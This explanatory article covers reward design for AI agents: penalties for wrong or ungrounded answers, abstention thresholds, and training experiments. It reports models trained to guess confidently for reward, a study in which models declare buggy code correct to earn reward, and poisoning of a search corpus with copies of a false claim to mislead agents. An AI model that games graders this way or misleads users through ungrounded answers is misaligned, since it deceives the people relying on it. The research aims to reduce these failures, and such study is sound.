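# Reward penalties for ungrounded answers and when AI agents abstain

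## What an agent can do besides answer, and why guessing pays

A language-model agent is a language model that takes several steps before it ends a task, such as searching the web, reading what it finds, running a calculation or writing to the user. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If right answers earn points and everything else earns nothing, the agent does best by always answering, even when it has found nothing to base an answer on. A reward penalty for ungrounded answers takes points away when an answer lacks support, so searching further, asking the user a question or saying "I don't know" can become the better choice.

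Suppose a user asks an agent how many people worked at the fictional Brannock shipyard when it closed. The agent searches and finds a company history that gives the workforce as 640 in 1978, and a newspaper article that dates the closure to 1983. It has five choices. It can answer "640", although that figure is from five years before the closure. It can search again, perhaps for the redundancy notices of 1983. If the article mentions that the yard reopened and then shut for good in 1991, the agent can ask the user which closure they mean (clarification). It can hand the question to an archivist or a more capable model (escalation). Or it can abstain and end the task by reporting that it found no workforce figure for the year of closure.

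An agent's choices burden different people. Searching again takes computing time and delays the result, asking for clarification takes the user's attention, and escalating takes the time of whoever receives the question. Abstaining takes little computing time but leaves the user without an answer, while the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the user loses by relying on it.

### Grounded answers and correct answers

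An answer is grounded if evidence the agent has obtained supports it, and correct if it is true. An answer is usually both or neither, but it can be one without the other. Suppose 410 people worked at the shipyard when it closed in 1983.

| Answer | Example | Does a wrong-answer penalty apply? | Does a grounding penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and right | The agent finds the redundancy notice, which lists 410 workers, and answers "410" | No | No |
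| Supported and wrong | The agent finds a newspaper report that misprints the figure as 140, and answers "140" | Yes | No |
| Unsupported and right | The agent finds no figure for 1983, guesses "410" and happens to be right | No | Yes |
| Unsupported and wrong | The agent finds only the 1978 figure and gives "640" as the number at closure | Yes | Yes |

The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) applies it to fluent output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to the context. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods and note that other researchers use it for output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt.

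Most training experiments penalise wrong answers as a proxy for ungrounded ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a typical example, uses medical multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics. It rewards correct answers, gives a partial reward for "I don't know" and deducts points for incorrect answers. This proxy is convenient because a program can compare an answer with a reference solution, whereas judging whether the evidence supports it requires reading the evidence. The penalty also discourages guessing on average, since guesses are wrong more often than researched answers. In individual cases, though, it rewards lucky guesses and penalises agents that faithfully report a bad source.

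### How training turns rewards into behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a language-model agent, the network is the policy, and its actions are pieces of text, such as part of an answer, a search query, or "I don't know". Training adjusts the network to increase its average reward.

The experiments on abstention mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. The checker compares the model's response with a known solution or runs the code in the response against tests (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026).

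Many of these experiments update the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. Suppose that in ten attempts at a hard question, a model guesses right once, guesses wrong six times and says "I don't know" three times. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.3. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation (this division is called group normalisation). The right guess therefore scores (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3, and each of the other nine attempts scores (0 − 0.1)/0.3, or about −0.33. The update makes the right guess more probable and discourages the other nine attempts equally, whether they were abstentions or wrong answers. If all ten attempts had failed,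 their rewards would have been identical and the question would have had no effect on the model.

Trainers often add a KL anchor, which subtracts points as the model's outputs drift from those of the model it started from. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution lies from another. A stronger anchor preserves more of the starting model's behavior, good and bad, so the reward changes the model less.

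### Why a 10% guess beats an abstention

An agent with a 10% chance of guessing each of 1,000 questions right will get about 100 right and 900 wrong if it always guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, it scores about 100, because the wrong answers don't lower the total. If it always abstains, it scores 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, makes the same point with a birthday: a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" never scores. Deducting one point for each wrong answer would lower the guesser's score to about −800 and make abstaining the better policy. In general, a guess raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

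Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that two stages of a model's development favour guessing. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Their proof relates generating text to a simpler task, classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are small when the model is well calibrated and the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones. Where facts follow no pattern, the classifier must make many errors, and so must the model. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.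 The bound applies only to pretrained models, and later training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain.

The model often does not abstain, on their account, because of how developers grade the results. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, however uncertain the model is. This holds even with access to search, whenever the search fails to settle the question. Asking for clarification also scores 0.

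Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to that paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model once with no scoring rule in the prompt, and once with an instruction that only right answers count and that the model should guess if unsure.

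| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. Deducting one point per error reverses the order, with GPT-5-mini scoring −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. The two GPT-5-mini rows give a nearly direct measurement of how much guessing adds to accuracy. When told to guess, the model answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points. On balance, about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, close to the 10% guess above, yet the change still counts as an improvement when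 measured by accuracy.

The same scoring discourages developers from adopting remedies. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Errors fell in every model, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. With a one-point penalty for errors the same check raised all four scores. (Stating a penalty in the prompt also made the models abstain more, though not enough when the penalty was high.)

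These results show that common scores favour guessing, but they do not show that training on such scores makes a model guess more, because neither paper compared the same model trained under two different rewards.

### What happens to refusal during training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO that does not need to compare a group of attempts at one question. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. In the standard runs, however, every problem had a solution and only the correct solution earned the reward of 1, so a refusal could never earn it.

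Training made the models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. On unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Refusal rates were already low before training, but they fell further in all four models. Afterwards, no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of the three unanswerable test sets.

In one of their examples, the original problem has someone write consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erase one of them. The solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so the problem no longer has a unique solution. The model with standard training assumed the set contained 18 numbers, which the problem did not state, and answered "37". In the terms of the table above, this is an ungrounded answer, and it results from a reward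 that gave no credit for noticing that information was missing.

Shi and colleagues largely reversed the effect by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which "I don't know" earned the full reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model's behavior barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

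It is unclear how far the repair extends. Another model, o3-mini, wrote the unanswerable problems, and two of the authors judged about 87% of its changes correct in a sample they checked. The repaired Qwen model also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but this is weak evidence of transfer from mathematics, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical and a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well. Noticing that a problem lacks a premise is also a different skill from judging that one's own answer is probably wrong.

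Expected reward alone does not predict where training ends. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a model that must say whether a piece of code is correct. The model can report a bug and give an input on which the code fails, which a program can check, or it can declare the code correct, which tests can never fully confirm. When the tests miss a bug, declaring the code correct always earns the reward, while an honest attempt to exhibit the bug earns it only if the attempt succeeds. The study compared rewarding such attempts only when the checker confirmed the failing input with rewarding them at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both schemes had the same expected reward at the start of training, yet training could end in opposite places. A model can earn more by getting better at finding bugs only when the reward depends on confirmation.

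### Exams, reject rules and three-valued rewards

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues list tests that have deducted marks for errors or given partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived an optimum rule for when a classifier should decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states that under this rule, the classifier should abstain when the expected penalty for a prediction exceeds the penalty for rejecting the input.

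Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, applied the idea to training a question-answering agent. The agent moved from one entity to the next through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and tried to stop at the entity that answered the question. It was not a modern language model. When "no answer" earned as much as a right answer, the agent learned to give no answer every time. The researchers therefore set the rewards at +10 for a right answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for a wrong one. On a public dataset, the share of given answers that were right rose from 24.75% to 40.11%. The agent answered about 58% of the questions, and right answers as a share of all questions fell by only 1.3 percentage points.

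The agent abstained more often than those reward values would predict. A penalty one hundredth the size of the reward should make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds about 1%, yet the agent left about 42% of the questions unanswered. When Godin and colleagues cut the reward for a right answer to 0.625, which puts the break-even chance at about 14%, the agent answered almost nothing. A likely reason is that the agent learned to abstain before it learned to find answers. An untrained agent in a graph of 14,505 entities almost always stops at a wrong one, so "no answer" would have earned more than answering early in training.

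## Choosing the size of the penalty

The wrong-answer penalty λ determines how likely an agent must be to be right before answering is worthwhile. Let q be its chance of being right on a particular question. It earns 1 with probability q and loses λ with probability 1 − q, so its expected score for answering is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when (1 + λ)q − λ is greater than 0. Adding λ to both sides and dividing by 1 + λ gives

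q > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, because an agent that is right three times for every error breaks even. The last column of the table gives the expected score for answering when the agent has an 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Expected score at q = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
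| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 19 | 95% | −3.0 |
| 99 | 99% | −19.0 |

A designer who starts from a threshold t can find the penalty with λ = t/(1 − t). The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 100%, and no finite penalty produces a threshold of exactly 100%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives this formula but lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The correct figure is 3, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of only 67%.)

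The threshold t is the minimum chance of being right at which the agent should answer a question, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is usually higher than t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that knows its chances and follows the rule exactly is right on at least a share t of the questions it answers. The paper describes this as ideal behaviour, because a trained model may misjudge its chances or fail to follow the rule.

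### Giving points for abstaining

Some designers also give abstention its own reward, a. Answering is then better when (1 + λ)q − λ is greater than a, which moves the threshold to

(λ + a)/(1 + λ).

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* fixes λ at 1 and varies a, so its threshold is (1 + a)/2. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 0.5 (a = −0.5) gives 25%. At a = 1 the threshold reaches 100% and the agent gains nothing by answering, which is why Godin and colleagues' agent at first never answered.

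A designer can also drop the penalty. If errors earn 0 and abstention earns r, then λ = 0 and a = r, so the threshold is r. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a different scheme, in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is then q − τ, so the threshold is τ.

These four sets of rewards all give a threshold of 75%:

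| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

They agree because the decision depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the three rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the threshold. The threshold equals the reward for abstaining minus the reward for a wrong answer, divided by the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong answer.

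The scale of the rewards affects how large a difference between two systems looks. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared two ways of getting open models to abstain at a threshold of 90%. The better one led by 0.006 points a question when abstention scored 0.9 and errors scored 0, and by 0.063 when abstention scored 0 and errors scored −9. An assessor comparing published scores therefore needs to know which scale each one uses. The scale can also matter in training, where a penalty of 99 may produce very large updates. He et al. multiply all the rewards by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks to 1 − t during training, which brings the penalty below 1 by the end without changing the threshold.

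### Setting the penalty from costs

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' billing questions. A right answer is worth £10 to the company (B), a wrong one costs £40 in refunds and complaints (C), and a question left unanswered costs £5 because some customers give up (K). Answering is worth qB − (1 − q)C on average, while abstaining is worth −K. Answering is therefore better when

q > (C − K)/(B + C).

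With these figures the threshold is (40 − 5)/(10 + 40), or 70%. The company should measure all three amounts from the same starting point, such as its position before the customer asked. If it counted the avoided £5 as part of the benefit of a right answer, B would be £15 and the threshold would fall to 64%.

The matching penalty is λ = (C − K)/(B + K), which here is 35/15, or about 2.3. The numerator is how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining, and the denominator is how much better a right answer is than abstaining. Dividing C by B would give a penalty of 4 and a threshold of 80%, which is too cautious because it ignores the loss from abstaining.

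Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A λ of 100 puts the threshold at 99%. That would be the right value if a wrong diagnosis did 100 times as much harm as a right one did good, and giving no diagnosis did no harm. If giving none does a tenth as much harm as a wrong one (B = 1, C = 100, K = 10), λ falls to about 8 and the threshold to 89%. In high-stakes uses, the estimate of K can therefore matter as much as the estimate of C. K depends on what happens after the agent abstains. A patient whose question goes straight to a doctor is harmed less than one who gets no further help.

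Mohamadi and colleagues also want λ to reflect the time it takes to check an answer, which ranges from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. If the billing company spends £3 checking each answer, the threshold rises from 70% to (40 + 3 − 5)/50, or 76%, assuming the check doesn't prevent any losses. A check that catches most errors before they reach the customer also reduces C, which may bring the threshold below 70%.

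Designers will rarely know these costs exactly. If a wrong billing answer could cost anywhere from £20 to £80, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. How much this matters depends on how many questions the agent has a 50% to 83% chance of answering correctly.

The formula penalizes only wrong answers. A correct but unsupported answer may cause problems of its own, which call for a separate grounding penalty.

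### How abstention responds to the penalty

Suppose an agent's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across its questions, and its estimates of those chances are exact. It abstains when its chance of being right is below the threshold t, which happens on a share t of the questions. It answers the remaining 1 − t, where its chance of being wrong ranges from 0 to 1 − t and averages (1 − t)/2. It therefore answers (1 − t)²/2 of all questions incorrectly.

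| Penalty λ | Abstentions | Right answers | Errors | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 95% |

The penalty, λ, is the number of right answers the designer is willing to lose to prevent one more error. Raising it from 0 to 1 prevents 37.5 errors per hundred questions and loses 12.5 right answers. Raising it from 3 to 9 prevents only 2.6 errors and loses 12.4 right answers, nearly five for each error prevented.

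The table also shows why a target for overall accuracy should not be used as the threshold in the formula. If an operator wants 90% of the given answers to be right, λ = 4 is enough for this agent, because it sets the threshold at 80% and the answers above that threshold are right 90% of the time. Using 90% as the threshold would mean setting λ = 9, which would halve coverage from 20% of questions to 10%.

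Real questions may fall into groups instead. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 60% of its questions, perhaps those whose answer is in a database it can search, and a 20% chance on the other 40%. When λ is below 0.25, it answers everything and gets 38% of all questions wrong. When λ is between 0.25 and 9, the threshold lies between 20% and 90%, so the agent abstains on the hard 40% and errors fall to 6% of all questions. Raising λ from 0.5 to 8 therefore has no effect on its behavior. Once λ passes 9, the threshold exceeds 90% and the agent abstains on every question.

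*Honesty Is a Race* reports a jump of this kind in training. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right on about 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered, which makes the break-even penalty 2.34. After training with penalties below that figure, the model abstained on 1–3% of test problems. After training with a penalty four times that figure, it abstained on at least 99%. The problems varied in difficulty, but the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, as if each had the average 70% chance of being answered correctly. No penalty will make an agent selective if it cannot tell its easy questions from its hard ones, because all its questions are then in effect a single group.

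Before training, a designer can check whether questions cluster around similar success rates by having the model try each question in a sample several times. If few questions have success rates between 50% and 83%, the billing company above doesn't need a more precise estimate of what an error costs. If many questions have success rates just above the planned threshold, a slightly larger penalty could make the agent abstain on most of the questions it would otherwise answer.

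### What overconfidence does

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows q. Suppose that λ is 3 and the agent believes it has a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%. It expects to earn 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 by answering, so it answers. On average it earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, less than the 0 it would have earned by abstaining.

An agent that answers a question it should have left alone loses (1 + λ)(t − q) points on average, where t is the threshold for answering and q is the true chance of being right. Underconfidence also loses points. An agent that believes its chance is 60% when it is really 90% abstains at λ = 3 and forgoes 0.6 points on average. At high penalties, answering wrongly can be much worse than abstaining wrongly, because a wrong answer can lose λ points while abstaining never forgoes more than the 1 point for a right answer.

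A larger penalty can make up for overconfidence only if the overconfidence is consistent. Suppose an agent always believes 95% when its true chance of being right is 75%, and its beliefs otherwise rise with its true chances. Then λ = 19 makes it abstain when its true chance is below 75%. But if some of its 95% beliefs are accurate and others are far too high, a penalty large enough to stop the unreliable answers also stops the reliable ones.

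Overconfidence matters most when a model must judge for itself whether a stated penalty makes answering worthwhile. In reinforcement learning, rewards depend on actual results, so an agent that keeps answering questions it gets right 60% of the time will average −0.6 on them however confident it is. Training will discourage those answers if the agent can learn to recognise such questions. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, the reward rule gives the model an incentive without ensuring that it knows its chance of success.

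Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured how overconfidence affects the scores of models they had not trained. They gave ten models very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam and stated the penalty for errors, λ, in the prompt. The models reported average confidences between 51% and 94%, and in most of them the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 50 percentage points. At penalties of 10 and above, every model scored well below zero. The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and counted an answer only when the reported confidence exceeded λ/(1 + λ). All ten scores improved, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost 0 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But none rose above 0 because the reported confidences were too high, so always abstaining would still have been better.

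### When costs differ between users

A penalty fixed in training gives the agent one threshold for answering, but its users may need different ones. A wrong date would do little harm to a student checking it for a quiz but could do a great deal to a journalist about to print it. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

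A compromise penalty can serve one group of users badly. Suppose the agent with evenly spread chances has two equal groups of users, and an error loses the first group 1 point and the second group 9. With λ = 3 for everyone, the first group averages 0.19 points a question, compared with 0.25 at its own best threshold. The second group averages −0.06 instead of 0.05, so an agent that never answered would serve it better.

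Some errors also cost more than others. Misstating a bill by a few pence is not as bad as telling a customer to pay it twice, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme with only right, wrong and "I don't know" does not account for the size of errors. If the billing agent's errors cost £20 on some topics and £60 on others, the best thresholds are 50% and 79%. With a single threshold based on the £40 average, the agent abstains too often on the £20 topics and answers too often on the £60 topics.

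Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. In the 2025 version, the prompt includes a threshold t and states that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Their 2026 paper in *Nature* calls this an open rubric. Moon restates that paper's rule as giving t for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the penalty-free scale with threshold t.

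Kalai and colleagues intend the rule mainly for tests. If a test deducts points without saying so, developers must guess how cautious to make their models, and no imperfect model can be best at every possible penalty. If each question states its threshold, one model can in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting its answers. Grading is then objective even if the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary or random. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated thresholds to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes, because developers already compete on them. An operator could also state a threshold for each user or task in a product's prompt.

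This answers the objection only if models follow the stated rule, and most of the evidence suggests they don't. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models from 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang and colleagues also found that abstention barely changed across penalties from 0.1 to 100, even after they told the models to use their confidence when deciding. The four frontier models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues did respond, but Moon notes that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

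The wording may explain part of the difference, since Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues described a penalty for errors, while the 2026 rule describes a reward for abstaining. The two are equivalent in the formula, but a model may respond to them differently. In *I-CALM*, Zong and colleagues (2026) announced payoffs for answering and abstaining, asked models for their confidence and added guidance on truthfulness and humility. This reduced the share of wrong answers among those given, without retraining. According to Moon, the models in that study responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

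Moon's own experiments suggest that models may respond to the option of abstaining without taking the threshold into account. He tested 12 versions of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the 2026 rule on trivia questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point with that line and lowered it by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds. Overconfidence cannot fully explain this, because the models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

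An operator can instead keep the threshold outside the model. The model always produces an answer and an estimate of its chance of being right, and a separate program releases the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold for that user. Moon tried this after correcting the models' estimates against questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, the program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. It scored higher than the "I abstain" line, which left the models answering only 7%. The correction did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the system scored worse than one that always abstains. He and colleagues instead trained a single model to change how often it abstains according to the target in the prompt.

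## Deciding and checking whether an answer is grounded

A grounding penalty requires checking whether the agent's evidence supports its answer, and designers have four main ways to do this. The table shows what each one misses when the agent answers the Brannock shipyard question with "410", the figure given in the 1983 redundancy notice.

| Check | What the designer needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
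| Compare the answer with a known answer | The right answer | Passes a guess of "410" made without evidence |
| Require that the agent retrieved the deciding passage | The right answer and a label on the passage that states it | Passes an agent that retrieved the notice but guessed anyway; fails one that found the figure in a union record |
| Score the agent's quotation against a reference quotation | The right answer and the sentences that support it | Fails a good quotation from another document; can pass a quotation with a wrong number |
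| Have a model judge whether the cited source supports the answer | A reliable judge | Passes or fails answers through the judge's own errors; does not detect a mistake in the source |

The first three need a known answer, which limits them to prepared questions. A model judge can also assess open-ended work, such as a research report with dozens of claims.

### Rewarding an agent for finding the evidence

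In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) made retrieval of the deciding passage part of the reward, because search agents tend to treat many copies of one claim as independent confirmation. They took 1,114 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article and added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the corpus, leaving the passage with the right answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers across five general-purpose models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and seven released search agents trained by reinforcement learning. Larger models did no better, with 61% overturned at 7 billion parameters and 63% at 32 billion.

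One question asks when the person who employed the architect William Flannery entered the publishing business. Flannery's article names William Randolph Hearst as his employer, and Hearst's article gives the year as 1887. The eight false copies give 1890. Search-R1, one of the released agents, searched once, received three of the copies and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

The false copies mislead agents mainly by keeping them from retrieving the deciding passage. Yang and colleagues tested one model and two agents they had trained from it, using questions each had answered correctly with the unaltered corpus. The systems retrieved the deciding passage in 53% to 72% of attempts with one false copy, but in only 20% to 31% with eight. When they retrieved it, they switched to the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% when they did not.

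In an ordinary corpus, the first passage that states an answer is often right, so rewarding only correct answers gives the agent little reason to keep searching. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their agent on the original corpus and five altered versions of it.

| Version | Change to the corpus | Response that earns full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Adds paraphrases of the deciding passage | The original answer |
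| Inject | Adds copies of a short false claim | The original answer |
| Consistent | Adds copies of the same claim with the right answer | The original answer |
| Rewrite | Edits the deciding passage to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Delete | Hides the deciding passage | Abstention |

The true and false copies differ only in the answer, so the agent can't learn to reject false claims by their style. The Rewrite version rewards the agent for reporting what its source says even when the source is false, so it trains for grounding instead of correctness.

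The reward has four levels:

- +1 for the right answer after retrieving the deciding passage, or for abstaining when that passage is hidden
- α, a number between 0 and 1, for the right answer without the deciding passage
- 0 for abstaining when the corpus contains the answer
- −λ for anything else

An agent that has the deciding passage faces the usual threshold of λ/(1 + λ). Without the passage, a right answer earns only α, so the expected score for answering is

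αq − λ(1 − q) = (α + λ)q − λ.

This is greater than 0 when

q > λ/(α + λ).

With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 67%, instead of 50%. Yang and colleagues used much lower values in their runs, λ = 0.10 and α = 0.25, which give thresholds of 9% with the passage and 29% without it.

Both thresholds hold only if the corpus contains the answer. An agent whose search has failed can't be sure that it does, and abstaining earns 1 instead of 0 if the passage is hidden. If the chance of that is d, abstaining earns d on average, and the threshold becomes (λ + d)/(α + λ). At the published values, a 10% chance raises the threshold from 29% to 57%. A 25% chance raises it to 100%, so even a certain answer earns no more than abstaining. The mix of answerable and unanswerable training questions can therefore affect the agent's caution more than λ does.

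To encourage further searching, the agent also receives a bonus of 0.3 for reaching the deciding passage and up to 0.15 for reaching the intermediate articles that lead to it. An agent that finds everything receives 0.45 whether it then answers or abstains. Its expected score is (1 + λ)q − λ + 0.45 for answering and 0.45 for abstaining, so the bonus does not change the threshold for answering. If the designer gave the bonus only for right answers, a right answer would earn 1.45, and at λ = 1 the threshold would fall from 50% to 41%.

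In the first stage of training, a 32-billion-parameter model solved questions with a list of the relevant articles in its prompt. The researchers kept the attempts that followed the evidence properly, removed the list from the prompts and trained smaller models to imitate those attempts. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward above, but without group normalisation, which can erase the effect of λ.

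The results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs for EchoSpec, were:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on right answers only | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned by eight false copies | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Deciding passage retrieved despite eight false copies | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Right answers despite eight false copies | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstentions when the passage was hidden | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
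| Accuracy when answering, seven ordinary question sets | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

EchoSpec halved the share of answers that false copies overturned, but the agent still answered only one question in six correctly when those copies were present. The agent also abstained less often than the untrained model when the passage was hidden. It abstained on 27.8% of questions with the passage available and only about ten points more with it hidden. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B did better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions with the passage hidden and 25.0% with it available.

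Some of the resistance to false copies depended on familiar wording. Eight false copies overturned 19% of the Qwen agent's right answers when the same model family wrote the copies for training and testing, and 39% when a different model wrote the test copies. All the tests used a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia, whereas on the live web, rankings change and people actively promote misleading pages.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the imitation stage, false copies overturned 69% of right answers, and without the reinforcement learning stage they overturned 47%. Setting λ to 0 barely changed how often false copies overturned right answers, but it cut abstention on hidden evidence to 21%. Setting α to 1, so that right answers earned full reward with or without the deciding passage, also made no clear difference to how often they were overturned (31%,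 against 32% in the comparable run). However, when the copies were true, it reduced how often the agent reached the deciding passage from 31% to 26%. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for the smaller reward for answers without evidence, and it tested removing that reward in a single run.

### Whether a lucky answer should earn less

One argument for rewarding correct answers less when they are ungrounded is that the reward reinforces everything the agent did to reach the answer, including careless steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that training small models using GRPO, with rewards for the final answer alone, made their reasoning less faithful to the evidence even when their answers were right. A second argument is that an answer without a source is less useful to the user. A journalist who receives "410" without the redundancy notice has to find a source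 before printing the figure.

The wrong-answer penalty already discourages guessing, and an extra deduction for ungrounded answers can make the agent abstain when its answer would have been useful. The grounding check may also misclassify correct answers learned in training as lucky guesses. If a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, requiring it to retrieve a passage adds a search without improving the answer. The check may also count an answer as ungrounded when the agent found good support in a document that nobody labelled.

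A deduction is most justified when someone has to pay for the missing support. The billing company in the previous section gains £15 from a right answer compared with an abstention and loses £35 from a wrong one. If it must keep a source on file for every right answer, and finding one afterwards costs £6, a right answer without a source is worth only £9 more than an abstention. α is then 9/15, or 0.6, and the threshold for unsupported answers rises from 70% to 35/(9 + 35), or about 80%. If nobody needs the source, α should be 1, unless the designer wants to discourage careless reasoning during training.

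### Scoring quotations and relevance

An agent can retrieve a passage without using it, so *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the model quote its evidence. The model receives a question with a few passages and does no searching. It can either quote the sentences that settle the question and then answer, or state that the passages are insufficient and then offer an answer from memory. In the training data, half the questions came with the supporting passages and the other half came with distracting passages instead.

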